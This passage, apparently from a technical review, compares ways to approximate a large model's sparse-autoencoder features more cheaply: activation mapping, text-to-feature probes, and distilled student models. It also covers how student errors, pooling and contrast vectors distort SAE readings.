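| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) |

The figures are prediction losses, and the percentages compare the combined model with the large one. In the Pythia and Gemma pairs, the combined model predicts worse than the small model alone, even though half of it comes from the better model. In the GPT-2 pair, the two are about equal. The mapped activations evidently lack much of what the later layers need.

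The same experiment had better results for two other mappings, but neither measures how well mapping from small to large works. Mapping from large to small raised the small model's loss by 8% to 17%, because a large model's activation usually contains most of what the small one needs. Mapping up and then back down raised the loss by less than 1%, but the map down can undo the map up even when the intermediate vector is wrong for the teacher.

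Part of the loss is unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's have 3,584, so the mapped activations can vary in at most 2,304 dimensions. The small model may also never have computed some of the information. These losses don't limit what a student can achieve, because training it to match the teacher's activations can adjust all of its weights. They do show that a matrix can't extract a copy of the teacher's activations from existing small models.

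#### What happens to SAEs, probes and steering vectors

Chen and colleagues measured SAE quality only in the opposite direction, applying the small model's SAE to the large model. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space, passed them through the SAE, and mapped the output back. Unexplained variance rose from 0.21 on the 2B model to 0.42 on the 9B for Gemma, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2, and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia. They report no figures for applying a large model's SAE to activations mapped from a small one, so this approach has no published measure of how well the features agree.

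They got their most useful result for SAEs by using a transferred SAE as the starting point for a new one on the larger Pythia model. Training then reached the same high explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute. The stitch took about 1% of the compute of a full SAE run, not counting the compute for collecting activations. Unlike training a student, this method helps when the teacher has no SAE yet.

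Probes transferred better. On average over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia 70M's activations and applied to activations mapped down from the 160M model did about as well as one trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features were less reliable, and those for code and for identifying languages often failed until Chen and colleagues retrained them on the mapped features.

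Steering vectors, the contrast vectors that change the language a model answers in, transferred well for some languages and barely for others. Chen and colleagues moved the vectors from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model and counted how often the larger model answered in the target language. For German, the transferred vector succeeded 83% of the time, against 85% for the 9B model's own vector. For Swedish the figures were 31% and 79%, and for Greek 4% and 87%. The comparison is noisy, since for French the transferred vector succeeded 69% of the time and the model's own vector only 9%.

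Transfer was generally better for languages that appear more often in OpenWebText, the text used to train the maps. An affine map probably learns little about directions that hardly vary in its training data. With chat models, vectors for following formatting instructions also transferred weakly, which Chen and colleagues say is probably because web text doesn't contain the special markers in a chat prompt.

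They also checked which SAE features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, so that a list of fruit might become a list of animals. They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. This is a problem for people examining documents, because they are usually interested in features about subject matter.

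#### When a map is worth trying

How much compute a map can save depends on which small models exist. Gemma 2 2B, stopped at the mapped layer, takes roughly a quarter of the compute of the 9B model stopped at its own. Truncation alone can save a similar amount at an early layer, and it is exact. The argument for a map is stronger if the teacher is very large and has a much smaller relative. All the tested pairs share a family and a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). If two models split text differently, their activations don't line up token by token, although one could still fit a map between their pooled vectors.

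### Predicting features directly from text

The seq2feature probe predicts 2,048 features of a Gemma 9B SAE at layer 20 directly from text, rather than from the model's activations. Its developer ran about 4,200 documents of web text, code, mathematics, reasoning and chat through Gemma and the SAE, then trained the probe to predict which features fire in a given stretch of text and how strongly. The break-even count is very low because the training set is so small. The finished probe runs on an ordinary processor.

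According to its developer, across passages, 95% of the features that the probe ranks in its top five fire in the SAE. Always naming the five most common features scores about 30%, so the probe has learned much more than which features are common.

This doesn't mean that seq2feature agrees with the teacher better than the Gemma student, which shared only 60% of the teacher's top 20 features on familiar text. The two tests are very different. A feature predicted by seq2feature counts as correct if it fires anywhere in the passage, and dozens of features fire on every token. Missing a passage's most important features doesn't lower the probe's score, whereas the Gemma student had to match the teacher's top 20.

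A text-to-feature model can predict only the features in its training set, which is its main limitation. Adding a feature requires more training and possibly another run of the teacher. For a fixed list of features, though, this design is simpler than activation distillation. If the list has only one feature, such as whether an AI wrote the text, an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples may do as well without a teacher.

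A fast predictor can also work as a filter. It might pick out 20,000 promising documents from a million, and the truncated teacher then computes exact results for only those. The filter's false positives add little computation, but the teacher never processes the relevant documents the filter misses.

### Choosing between them

For a one-off project, it is usually best to start by running the teacher only up to the target layer and saving its pooled vectors to disk. If memory is short, using 8-bit weights is also reasonable after checking them on a sample of documents. A student is worth considering when new text keeps arriving in large amounts, when the interesting features aren't known in advance, or when the hardware can't hold even half the teacher. The table shows resource use relative to a full teacher run, which is set to 1.

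| Route | Cost per new document | Match with the teacher's features | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the target layer | (ℓ + 1)/L; 0.53 for Gemma 3 4B at layer 17 | Exact | Access to the teacher's weights |
| Save pooled vectors | One teacher run, then almost nothing | Exact for pooled readings | A fixed collection; about 5 GB per million documents |
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights | Less memory; speed varies | Good reconstruction; no published comparison of features | Suitable software and a check on a sample |
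| Prune half the weights | No saving on ordinary hardware | Uncertain; the model itself may stop working | Sample text and hardware that skips zeros |
| Reuse the SAE on a fine-tuned version | Same as the fine-tuned model | Correlation of 0.96 in one case, 0.39 in another | A version close to the original |
| Map a small model's activations | About a quarter for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, both stopped early | Loses much of what the teacher's later layers use; features not measured | A small relative and paired activations |
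| Predict features from text | Close to zero | 95% of top-five predictions fire, by the developer's count | A fixed list of features and a few thousand labelled documents |
| Train a student on activations | About 0.01 for the Gemma student | 60% of the top 20 on familiar text, 32% on unfamiliar text | A teacher pass over the training text, then training |

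## Training a student to reproduce the teacher's activations

The basic procedure is to run the teacher over a large body of text, save its activations at one layer, and train a small transformer to predict them from the same text. Hardly anyone has tested the choices within this procedure on a student meant for use with an SAE, so much of the advice below comes from arithmetic or related work. The best-documented recipe is for text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for search. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstieß (2025) trained small embedding models to produce the same vectors as larger ones.

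### Choosing the layer and the target

The chosen layer needs an SAE, and the student has to reproduce the same activation that the SAE takes as input. The SAE's catalogue entry usually gives the details. For the Gemma 2 2B SAE at layer 12, Neuronpedia lists the location, the training text (a version of the Pile, a public text collection) and a context size of 1,024 tokens. Cutting longer documents into pieces of that length is safest, since the SAE's training data may not have included activations from later positions. The saved activations should also come from the version of the teacher, base or chat, that the SAE was trained on.

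If any of several layers would be a suitable target, an earlier one is probably easier for the student to imitate, because the teacher has done less computation by then. But running the teacher only up to an early layer also takes less compute, so a student saves the most compute at middle and late layers, where it is probably hardest to train.

The other choice is between one target per token and one pooled target per document. Pooled targets take far less storage and are enough for the contrast vectors and decoder scores used with the Gemma student. Anything that depends on single tokens, such as the SAE's encoder, needs token-level targets. Averaging over windows of, say, 50 tokens is a compromise that shows roughly where a feature occurs and takes a fiftieth of the storage that token-level targets need.

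### Matching the tokens

A token-level student should use the teacher's tokeniser, so that every token has exactly one target. A large vocabulary can add many parameters to a small student. With 250,000 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the table of starting vectors has 128 million parameters, over three times as many as the whole Gemma student. Storing 128 numbers per token and widening them to 512 with a matrix reduces the table to 32 million parameters. The table takes up memory but needs little computation, because the model looks up only one row for each token.

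Vujanic and Rückstieß point out that the teacher and student can use different tokenisers when the targets are pooled. Their method needs only the teacher's output vectors, so it would work even with a teacher whose weights are secret.

### Choosing the text

Vujanic and Rückstieß trained their student on about 6.5 million texts, roughly 65 times the 100,000 documents used for the Gemma student. They combined web pages and news with search queries, word definitions, and 30,000 single tokens. When they trained on parts of this mixture, queries helped retrieval more than documents did, but the best results came from using both.

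Their student still made its largest errors on technical terms, computer code and languages other than English, which they say the training data lacked. Someone who plans to use a student model on legal contracts should therefore include contracts in its training text, even if that raises the average training error.

### Storing the activations

Saving the targets means the teacher runs once instead of once per epoch. The storage needed is:

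number of vectors × width × bytes per number

At Gemma 3 4B's width of 2,560 and two bytes per number, each target takes 5,120 bytes. For 100,000 documents of 500 tokens, token-level targets take 256 gigabytes, while pooled targets, one per document, take about half a gigabyte. A billion token-level targets would take about 5 terabytes.

If the teacher's activations take up too much storage, one can compute them in batches, train on each batch once and delete it. The student then makes a single pass over more text, which probably improves its accuracy, but every training step requires new computation by the teacher.

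The choice of 16-bit format also matters, because float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504 and very large activations may overflow. The bfloat16 format has a much wider range but fewer significant digits.

### Very large activations and scaling

A few tokens, often the beginning-of-text marker, have unusually large activations. These also caused problems when SAEs trained on base models were applied to chat models. Suppose one token in a 500-token document has an activation 100 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, so it accounts for 10,000 / (10,000 + 499), or 95%, of the document's total squared length. Training a student on squared error would therefore mainly teach it to match that token's activation.

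In a model that reads from left to right, nothing comes before the opening marker, so its activation is the same in every document and the student has nothing to learn from it. It is best to leave the marker out of the loss and pooled averages. Otherwise it adds a fixed vector divided by the document's length to every average, which makes short documents look different from long ones regardless of their content. For other outliers, one can skip tokens whose activations exceed a maximum norm, but the student's output on those tokens will then be unreliable.

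Dividing all activations by one constant, such as their typical length, also helps by keeping the training values at a moderate scale. The student's output must then be multiplied by the same constant before it goes into the SAE. Vujanic and Rückstieß instead scale every output vector to length one, because their teachers do the same. A student used with an SAE shouldn't do this, since the SAE's thresholds depend on the activation's length.

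### The student's width and the rank limit

A small student is usually narrower than its teacher, so its last step has to widen its vectors. The simplest output head is a matrix plus a constant:

S(text) = W s + b

The output is Ws + b, where s is the student's final vector. This vector has d_S numbers, and the output has d_T numbers, the teacher's width. Because W has d_S columns and every output is b plus a combination of them, the output can vary in at most d_S dimensions, however long one trains the student.

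For a student of width 512 and a teacher of width 2,560, this leaves 2,048 dimensions in which the output never changes. If a feature's direction dᵢ lies entirely within them, its score is:

dᵢ · S(text) = dᵢ · W s + dᵢ · b = 0 + dᵢ · b

The score is the same for every text, so the student can't detect the feature at all. Most directions will lie only partly inside the student's range, and the student captures only that part.

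The classic example is *TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019), which trained a four-layer student to imitate the language model BERT. The student's activations have 312 dimensions and BERT's have 768, so a learned matrix connects the two. The student's imitation of any BERT layer can therefore cover at most 312 of the 768 dimensions.

How much a narrower student loses depends on how the variance in the teacher's activations is spread across dimensions, which one can measure before training. Principal component analysis finds the dimensions that hold the most variance. If the top 512 hold 90% of it, a linear head on a 512-wide student can explain at most 90%. One can also project the teacher's activations onto those 512 dimensions and check which features the SAE still detects. This gives only a rough ceiling for the student, because the dimensions with the most variance aren't necessarily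 the best ones for the SAE.

A wider student raises the limit, and so does a nonlinear head. For example, the head could expand the student's 512 numbers to 2,560, apply a nonlinear function and then multiply by a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix. This adds about 8 million parameters and lets the outputs span all 2,560 dimensions. The outputs still depend on only 512 numbers, so the head can't supply information that the student never computed.

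There is less evidence about how deep the student should be. Vujanic and Rückstieß started from an existing 23-million-parameter language model, so the student didn't have to learn English from the teacher's vectors alone. Otherwise, the practical approach is to train students of a few sizes briefly and compare them on held-out text.

### Choosing a loss

Let h be the teacher's activation, ĥ the student's prediction and e = ĥ − h the error. The main options are:

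- squared error: |e|²
- error length, the loss in *LEAF*: |e|
- cosine loss: 1 − (ĥ · h) / (|ĥ| |h|)
- feature-space error: Σ wᵢ (aᵢ · e)², where aᵢ is the direction that reads feature i and wᵢ is a weight

The usual training loss is squared error, or its average over coordinates, mean squared error. The prediction that minimizes it is the average of all the teacher activations consistent with the information the student has extracted from the text. Suppose a feature has strength 10 in one of five contexts that the student doesn't distinguish, and zero in the others. Predicting 2 in all five minimizes the error. If the SAE's threshold for that feature is 5, the SAE won't detect it in any of them.

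*LEAF* uses the length of the error vector as its loss, which is less sensitive than squared error to the texts with the largest errors. Doubling a text's error doubles the gradient with respect to the student's output under squared error, but doesn't change the size of that gradient under error length.

Cosine loss compares only directions, so it is zero even when the student's activation is half as long as it should be, provided it points the right way. A feature whose input should be 0.8 then gets 0.4 (ignoring the encoder's constant) and doesn't activate if its threshold is 0.5. Projections onto decoder directions all shrink by the same factor, so their ranking within a document is preserved, but comparisons between documents are no longer reliable. Cosine loss may be useful in addition to squared error, but using it alone is risky.

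#### Measuring error in the SAE's features

Comparing f(ĥ) with f(h), the SAE's final feature strengths, is the obvious way to preserve features, but it gives ordinary training no signal for correcting a feature that the student wrongly leaves off. JumpReLU outputs exactly zero below its threshold, so a small change to ĥ doesn't change that feature's strength.

Comparing the numbers before the threshold avoids this. For a token-level student, aᵢ is row i of the encoder. For pooled scores like those used with the Gemma student, it is the decoder direction dᵢ. Calculating the error for all 16,384 features takes about 42 million multiplications per vector, roughly as many as the Gemma student needs for a token. Fortunately, the sum can be rearranged:

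Σ wᵢ (aᵢ · e)² = eᵀ M e, where M = Σ wᵢ aᵢ aᵢᵀ

M has 2,560 × 2,560 entries and needs to be computed only once, before training. Computing the loss for each error then takes about 6.6 million multiplications, even with a million features. The feature-space loss is squared error that weights some directions more heavily than others. Adding a small amount of plain squared error would penalize errors in directions that get little weight from the SAE but that a probe might use.

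The shortcut works only if the weights are the same for every token, which rules out giving a feature extra weight on the tokens where it fires.

No published experiment seems to compare these losses by how well they preserve an SAE's features. Vujanic and Rückstieß tested whether matching more of the teacher's internals helps. After one epoch, the student trained with their plain loss scored 60.7 on a small retrieval benchmark. Adding losses from any of three earlier distillation methods, which match attention patterns or hidden states, lowered the score to between 53.7 and 55.3. The error in the output vectors was almost the same in all four cases. One short run on a small benchmark can't settle which loss is best, but two students with the same average error can evidently differ in usefulness.

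### Why squared error neglects rare features

Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000, and where it is active it carries 10% of the activation's squared length. If all activations are about equally long, its share of the total is:

1/10,000 × 10% = 0.00001, or 0.001%

If a feature accounts for 0.001% of the variance in the teacher's activations, a student that ignores it has almost the same loss as one that reproduces it perfectly. A thousand such features make up 1% of the variance, so a student could explain 99% of the variance and miss all of them.

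Averaging over documents makes this worse. In a 500-token document where the feature fires once, its contribution to the average is 500 times smaller than on the token, and its squared contribution 250,000 times smaller. About 5% of documents contain the feature, so its share of the total becomes:

5% × 10% / 250,000 = 0.000002%

This assumes that pooled vectors have about the same norm as single activations. Their norm is usually somewhat smaller, which would raise the figure a little. The figure also rises if the feature's occurrences cluster. A gardening feature that fires on 50 tokens in each gardening document has 50 times the share of a feature that fires equally often overall but only once per document. Pooling therefore preserves topics much better than brief remarks.

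A partial remedy is to run the SAE over the saved token activations, find the texts where important rare features fire, and show the student those texts more often. In 50 million tokens, a feature that fires once in 10,000 has about 5,000 examples, which may be enough if the loss gives them some weight. Increasing the weight of those tokens a hundredfold would raise the feature's share from 0.001% to about 0.1%. This helps only with known features that someone thought to include.

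### How activation matching began

Training a student to reproduce a teacher's activations goes back to work on image recognition. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) trained students that were narrower but deeper than their teachers. Such students were hard to train on labels alone, so the researchers trained a middle layer of the student to predict the output of a middle layer of the teacher, which they called a "hint". Because the student's layer was narrower, an added regressor mapped its output to the size of the teacher's, and the loss was half the squared error. On the CIFAR-10 benchmark, a student with about 2.5 million parameters reached 91.6% accuracy, against 90.2% for its teacher with 9 million.

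After the hint stage, Romero and colleagues trained the whole student on the correct labels and the teacher's predictions. Nothing in this second stage kept the student's middle layer close to the teacher's. A stand-in meant for use with the teacher's SAE therefore stops after the hint stage and keeps the regressor, which has the same function as the output head described above.

Jiao and colleagues applied this approach to transformers. They trained each student layer to match a chosen BERT layer, using mean squared error, and also matched the starting vectors and attention patterns. Their four-layer student had 14.5 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 109 million, and kept over 96.8% of the teacher's performance on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Like Romero and colleagues, they judged the match by task scores, so neither paper shows how accurately a student can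 reproduce activations.

#### Students that don't match their teachers

A student can do well on tasks and still differ a lot from its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021) distilled image classifiers by matching predictions, then measured how often student and teacher gave the same top answer. Even their best training method reached only 86% agreement on test images. They also found low agreement in text classification.

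A student can fail to match its teacher even when it has enough capacity to do so. Stanton and colleagues gave some students the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. After 5,000 epochs, such a student agreed with its teacher on only 83% of the images it had trained on. Students got close to 100% only when they started from a mixture of the teacher's weights and random weights. A mixture with 37.5% teacher weights was enough, but one with 25% wasn't.

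*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, a 2025 follow-up, studies the same question with small training sets. It found that students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more from distillation, but agreement again never reached 100%.

These students learned to match predictions. A stand-in's training may go better because it has a target for every coordinate of an activation, which gives it much more information per example. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a larger student or a longer run will close the gap.

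Stanton and colleagues found that more varied training images made it harder for students to match the teacher in training, but often improved the match on new images. Random noise and unrelated images made the match worse. So if a stand-in's training error rises after relevant new text is added, that is not a reason to remove the text.

### Embedding models that share a teacher's vector space

The students in *LEAF* are the closest large-scale counterparts to the Gemma student, because they too have to produce vectors that work with something built for the teacher. In a search engine, the teacher can convert all the documents to vectors in advance, and the student then converts each user's query. This works only if both models use the same coordinates.

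| | Search model | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's parameters | 109 million | 335 million |
| Student's parameters | 23 million | 23 million |
| Speed-up on documents | 6.5 times | 24.4 times |
| Share of teacher's score, student alone | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| Share of teacher's score, student for queries only | 97.7% | 96.9% |

Vujanic and Rückstieß trained each student for up to 100 hours on a single A100 GPU, using 30 epochs and batches of 32 texts. In a one-epoch test, the final error was 0.42 with batches of 32 and 0.46 with batches of 256, which suggests that many small updates work better than fewer large ones.

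A trained student can evidently reproduce its teacher's vectors accurately enough for search, but the vectors were less accurate than the scores suggest. The search model's average error was about 0.3, on vectors of length one. Two such vectors that are 0.3 apart have a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.3²/2, or about 0.955. This error does little harm in search, which ranks documents by their overall similarity to a query, because most documents rank far from the top. An SAE is more sensitive to error. In the made-up gardening example, the wrong feature came first at a cosine similarity of 0.93.

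The compression was also milder, at 5 to 15 times compared with 100 times for Gemma, and the target was an embedding model's final output. Nobody knows whether the activations in a chat model's middle layers are equally easy to reproduce.

Vujanic and Rückstieß mention an earlier attempt to translate between embedding models, in which regression alone wasn't enough. They think their own result differs because that project kept both models fixed and trained only a converter between them. If they are right, that is a reason to train a whole student rather than fit a map to an existing small model.

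### Draft models that predicted activations, then stopped

Another group used activation matching to speed up text generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The large model's output stays statistically the same, and it arrives sooner if most of the proposals are right.

In *EAGLE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a draft model to predict the large model's next activation just before the output layer. The large model's own output layer then converts the predicted activation into a token. They used Smooth L1 loss on the activations, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so outliers count for less than under squared error. They also added a loss on the predicted tokens, with a weight of 0.1.

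Predicting activations worked better than predicting tokens. With Vicuna 7B as the large model, a draft model that predicted tokens made generation 1.5 times as fast, and one that predicted activations made it 1.9 times as fast. Giving the second draft model the most recently chosen token as an additional input raised this to 2.8 times. The large model's output layer produced an acceptable token from the predicted activations about three-quarters of the time.

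This is limited support for using the draft model as a stand-in, because the draft model needs the large model's true activations for all the earlier text. It can't start until the large model has run, and it then predicts activations for only a few more tokens. Its errors build up even over those few tokens. With Vicuna 7B as the large model, 79% of the draft model's tokens were accepted when all its input activations were true ones, and 67% when four of them were its own predictions.

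#### Why EAGLE-3 dropped the target

In *EAGLE-3*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) stopped training the draft model to match activations. More training data had hardly improved the earlier design, and they concluded that the activation target was limiting it. A draft model only has to produce the right tokens, and forcing it to reproduce a whole activation uses capacity on details that don't affect the tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B on a chat benchmark, removing the activation loss raised the speed-up from 3.16 to 3.82 times, and giving the draft model activations from several layers raised it to 4.40.

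Once the draft model was no longer trained to match the large model's activations, its internal vectors ended up far from them. At first this made its second proposed token much less accurate, because it had to continue from a kind of vector it had never seen in training. Li and colleagues solved this by training the draft model on its own outputs.

*SEED* (2026) attributes the change mainly to this mismatch between training and use. But Li and colleagues say the activation loss helped the old draft model handle its own predictions, and that they removed it because it limited what the draft model could learn. Their explanation fits the experiment better, because removing the loss made the mismatch worse.

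Neither problem rules out a stand-in, because it reads existing text instead of continuing from its own imperfect activations, and its purpose is to reproduce the teacher's activations. A draft model, by contrast, succeeds when the large model accepts its tokens, even if it imitates the large model poorly in other respects, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) makes explicit. However, *EAGLE-3* suggests that accurate activations are hard for a small model to produce, and that the easiest way to get good predictions is to stop requiring them.

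Some later draft models still use activation matching. *FastEagle* (2025) keeps it as a secondary loss to stop errors from growing as they pass through the draft's layers. *VSpark* (2026) uses it for models that control robots, where two different tokens can stand for almost the same movement. An activation loss can penalize the draft less for a near miss, which a token loss would count as completely wrong.

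## Applying the teacher's sparse autoencoder to the student's output

The teacher's SAE runs on a student's output without changes. It works as intended if the student produces one vector per token, and the student's error is then the only new source of mistakes. If the student produces one vector per document, the encoder outputs incorrect feature activations even when that vector is exactly right.

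### How a student's error switches features on and off

For each feature i, the encoder computes an input zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of the encoder matrix. The feature fires if zᵢ is above its threshold θᵢ. When the student supplies h + e instead of h, the input becomes:

wᵢ · (h + e) + bᵢ = zᵢ + wᵢ · e

The error therefore shifts feature i's input by wᵢ · e. A silent feature fires falsely if the shift is larger than its distance below the threshold, θᵢ − zᵢ. An active feature stops firing if the shift lowers its input to the threshold or below.

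With JumpReLU, these changes are abrupt, because a feature's strength stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) uses a 16,384-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B whose thresholds run from 1.12 to 9.86. At the highest threshold, an input of 9.8 gives a strength of zero and an input of 9.9 gives a strength of 9.9. An error that pushes an input just past its threshold can therefore make the feature look strongly active.

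#### A worked example

Suppose none of the 16,384 features should fire, and all of them are equally far below their thresholds. Suppose also that the shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The expected number of false firings on one token is then:

| Distance below threshold | Chance that a feature fires falsely | False firings among 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
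| 2s | 2.28% | 373 |
| 3s | 0.135% | 22 |
| 4s | 0.003% | 0.5 |

The Gemma student's SAE typically has about 50 active features. If 50 should fire and the silent ones are 2s below their thresholds, false firings outnumber true ones by more than seven to one. At 3s, about three in ten of the listed features are false. The SAE that Mayne and colleagues used is less sparse, with 173 active features on average, but the 373 false firings expected at 2s would still outnumber those by more than two to one.

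Halving the student's error halves s, so a distance that was 2s becomes 4s, and the number of false firings drops from 373 to fewer than one. A modest improvement in the student can therefore turn a useless feature list into a good one.

The same error removes few true features. If the 50 active features are 2s above their thresholds, it pushes only about one of them below. False firings outnumber these losses because far more features are silent than active.

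For an error spread evenly over n coordinates, s is |wᵢ| |e| / √n. With 2,560 coordinates, an encoder row of length one and an error of length 100, s is about 2, so a feature must be about 6 below its threshold to be 3s away.

#### What the example leaves out

Real features vary in distance from their thresholds, and the few closest ones produce most of the false firings. If a tenth of the features are 2s below threshold and the rest are at least 5s below, the expected number of false firings falls from 373 to 37. One can measure the distances by running the teacher on a few thousand tokens and recording θᵢ − zᵢ for each feature.

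A student's errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly. They are probably largest where the student can't make a distinction that the teacher makes, such as between two similar topics. The errors would then probably lie along the directions of the features involved. Features with similar directions would switch on or off together, so one token might have no false firings and the next a dozen.

The errors may also not average to zero for each feature. Training on squared error weakens features that the student can't predict reliably, so the student would miss more true features than the example suggests and perhaps produce fewer false ones.

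### Why the encoder fails on an average

Encoding a document's average activation gives a different result from encoding each token and averaging the outputs, because the encoder sets every input below the threshold to zero.

For example, a feature with a threshold of 1 might have an input of 10 on one token of a 100-token document and −1 on each of the other 99. Encoding each token first gives one strength of 10 and 99 zeros, so the average strength is 10 / 100 = 0.1. Averaging first gives an input of (10 − 99) / 100 = −0.89, which is below the threshold, so the encoder outputs zero. The feature fired on one token, but the 99 negative inputs, which should have counted as zero, cancelled it out.

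A feature that fires on none of the tokens can't fire on their exact average, because its input for the average is the average of its inputs for the tokens, which can't exceed the largest of them. But the encoder does drop features that are active on only a few tokens. It keeps those with a high input throughout, which tend to be the least informative. This is probably why the encoder's readings were unusable for the Gemma student.

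Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured the mismatch on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. They averaged activations over each turn of a conversation and compared an ordinary token-level SAE with one trained on the averages. The figures are squared reconstruction errors, divided by the average squared length of the vectors:

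| SAE trained on | Error on single tokens | Error on turn averages |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Turn averages | 1.799 | 0.097 |

The token-level SAE's error more than doubles on averages. The SAE trained on averages reconstructs them best, but its error on single tokens is above 1, the error that an output of all zeros would give.

#### Training an SAE on averages

If the student is pooled, these results suggest training a new SAE on the teacher's averages. Der and colleagues did this in only about 1.5 hours on four H100 GPUs, because the training set has one vector per turn instead of one per token. However, they used 1.58 million turns, so the 100,000 documents used for the Gemma student might be too few. The new features also need new labels, and avoiding that work is one of the main reasons to reuse an existing SAE.

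Features from an SAE trained on averages may suit whole documents better than those from a token-level SAE. Der and colleagues show a response that wrongly claims 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The SAE trained on averages had active features for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the token-level SAE's features covered only digits and numerical reasoning. The researchers picked this example by hand to illustrate the contrast.

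Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, made a more systematic comparison using Qwen3.5 9B. They averaged activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from the SAE trained on averages represented high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% of those from a token-level SAE. They also tested passages in which someone abandons a plan and tries another, after removing cue words such as "wait". The SAE trained on averages detected 66% of these passages, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On passages with the original wording, a token-level SAE did best.

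Wang and colleagues also trained an SAE to predict the average of the neighbouring chunk instead of its own input. They used the SAE's features to search for a chunk that came from the same document as a given chunk but shared few words with it. The right chunk was among the top five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

None of these experiments involved a student. The safest way to use a student with Wang and colleagues' SAEs would be to cut documents into chunks of at most 512 tokens and process each chunk separately, as they did.

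### Projecting onto the decoder's directions

Projecting onto the decoder's directions, as with the Gemma student, avoids the averaging problem because the decoder is linear. If mⱼ is the average strength of feature j over the document's tokens, the pooled vector is approximately:

h̄ ≈ b_dec + Σⱼ mⱼ dⱼ

where b_dec is the decoder's constant. Since each direction has length one, the score of feature i is:

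dᵢ · h̄ ≈ mᵢ + Σ mⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) + dᵢ · b_dec

with the sum running over all the other features. The first term is the number one wants, and is 0.1 in the averaging example. The second is leakage from features whose directions overlap with feature i, and the third is a constant that doesn't depend on the document.

Leakage can easily be larger than the feature's own contribution. If 40 other features have an average strength of 2 and each overlaps with feature i by 0.05, they add 40 × 2 × 0.05 = 4 to its score, and its own contribution of 0.1 makes almost no difference. Negative overlaps cancel some of the leakage, but not reliably for any particular feature.

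The constant gives some features a high score in every document. Subtracting each feature's average score over a reference collection removes the constant, along with any leakage that all documents share. The adjusted score measures how much a document differs from a typical one along the feature's direction, which is often closer to what a reader wants to know.

Even after this adjustment, the scores aren't sparse, because projection has no threshold. They also can't all vary independently, because all 16,384 are calculated from 2,560 numbers. A negative score may mean that a feature is rarer than usual in the document, or only that some feature pointing the opposite way is more common.

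#### Keeping only a few features

Gradient pursuit can restore a short list of features. It discards the SAE's encoder and searches the decoder directions for a small number that add up to the vector. It starts with the direction that has the largest projection, adjusts the strengths to reduce the error, and then searches the remaining error for the next direction.

Gradient pursuit removes the leakage, but it can't correct the student's error. In the earlier made-up example, "gardening" was (1, 0), "farming" was (0.8, 0.6), and a gardening document had the pooled vector (3, 0). Projection scored farming at 2.4. Gradient pursuit gives gardening a strength of 3, which fits the vector exactly, so farming gets zero. But the student's inaccurate vector was (2.5, 1), and the best fit to that vector uses both features, with farming at 1.67 and gardening at 1.17.

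Lewis Smith tested gradient pursuit in an update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. With the same number of features per token, it usually preserved more of the model's predictive accuracy than the SAE's own encoder did. The two methods gave similar strengths to strongly active features, but the strengths they gave to weakly active ones were barely correlated. People label features by looking at where the encoder fires, so the labels are probably less reliable when gradient pursuit gives a feature a low strength.

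These tests used activations from single tokens. Nobody seems to have published a test on pooled vectors from either a teacher or a student. A document's average contains a little of every feature that fired anywhere in it, so a list of 50 features might leave out a lot.

### Decomposing contrast vectors

The SAE's encoder gives misleading results when used to find which features make up a contrast vector, such as one representing the difference between AI-written and human text. This happens even with the teacher's exact activations.

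Mayne and colleagues tried this on contrast vectors used for steering. Their main example was corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction. They built the vector from pairs of prompts given to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and encoded it with the SAE for layer 14. Then they encoded a vector of zeros for comparison:

| Feature | Strength for the corrigibility vector | Strength for a vector of zeros |
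|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The two results are almost the same because the contrast vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's bias, b_enc, determines most of the output. The same two features also ranked highest for the vectors of six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

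Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem. The model's activations share some components regardless of the text, and the encoder's constants offset them. For instance, activations are normally very negative along feature 4888's direction, so the encoder adds 86.20 to bring the input to around zero. Subtracting one class's average from another's removes the shared component, but the encoder still adds the constant meant to offset it.

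Contrast vectors also have meaningful negative parts, which the encoder can only output as zero. Of the features that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative examples, so the vector should have negative amounts of them. The encoder can also represent a negative amount of one feature as a positive amount of another. Feature 14004 fired on the negative prompts, and its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The encoder therefore detected feature 3517, which rarely fired on either kind of prompt.

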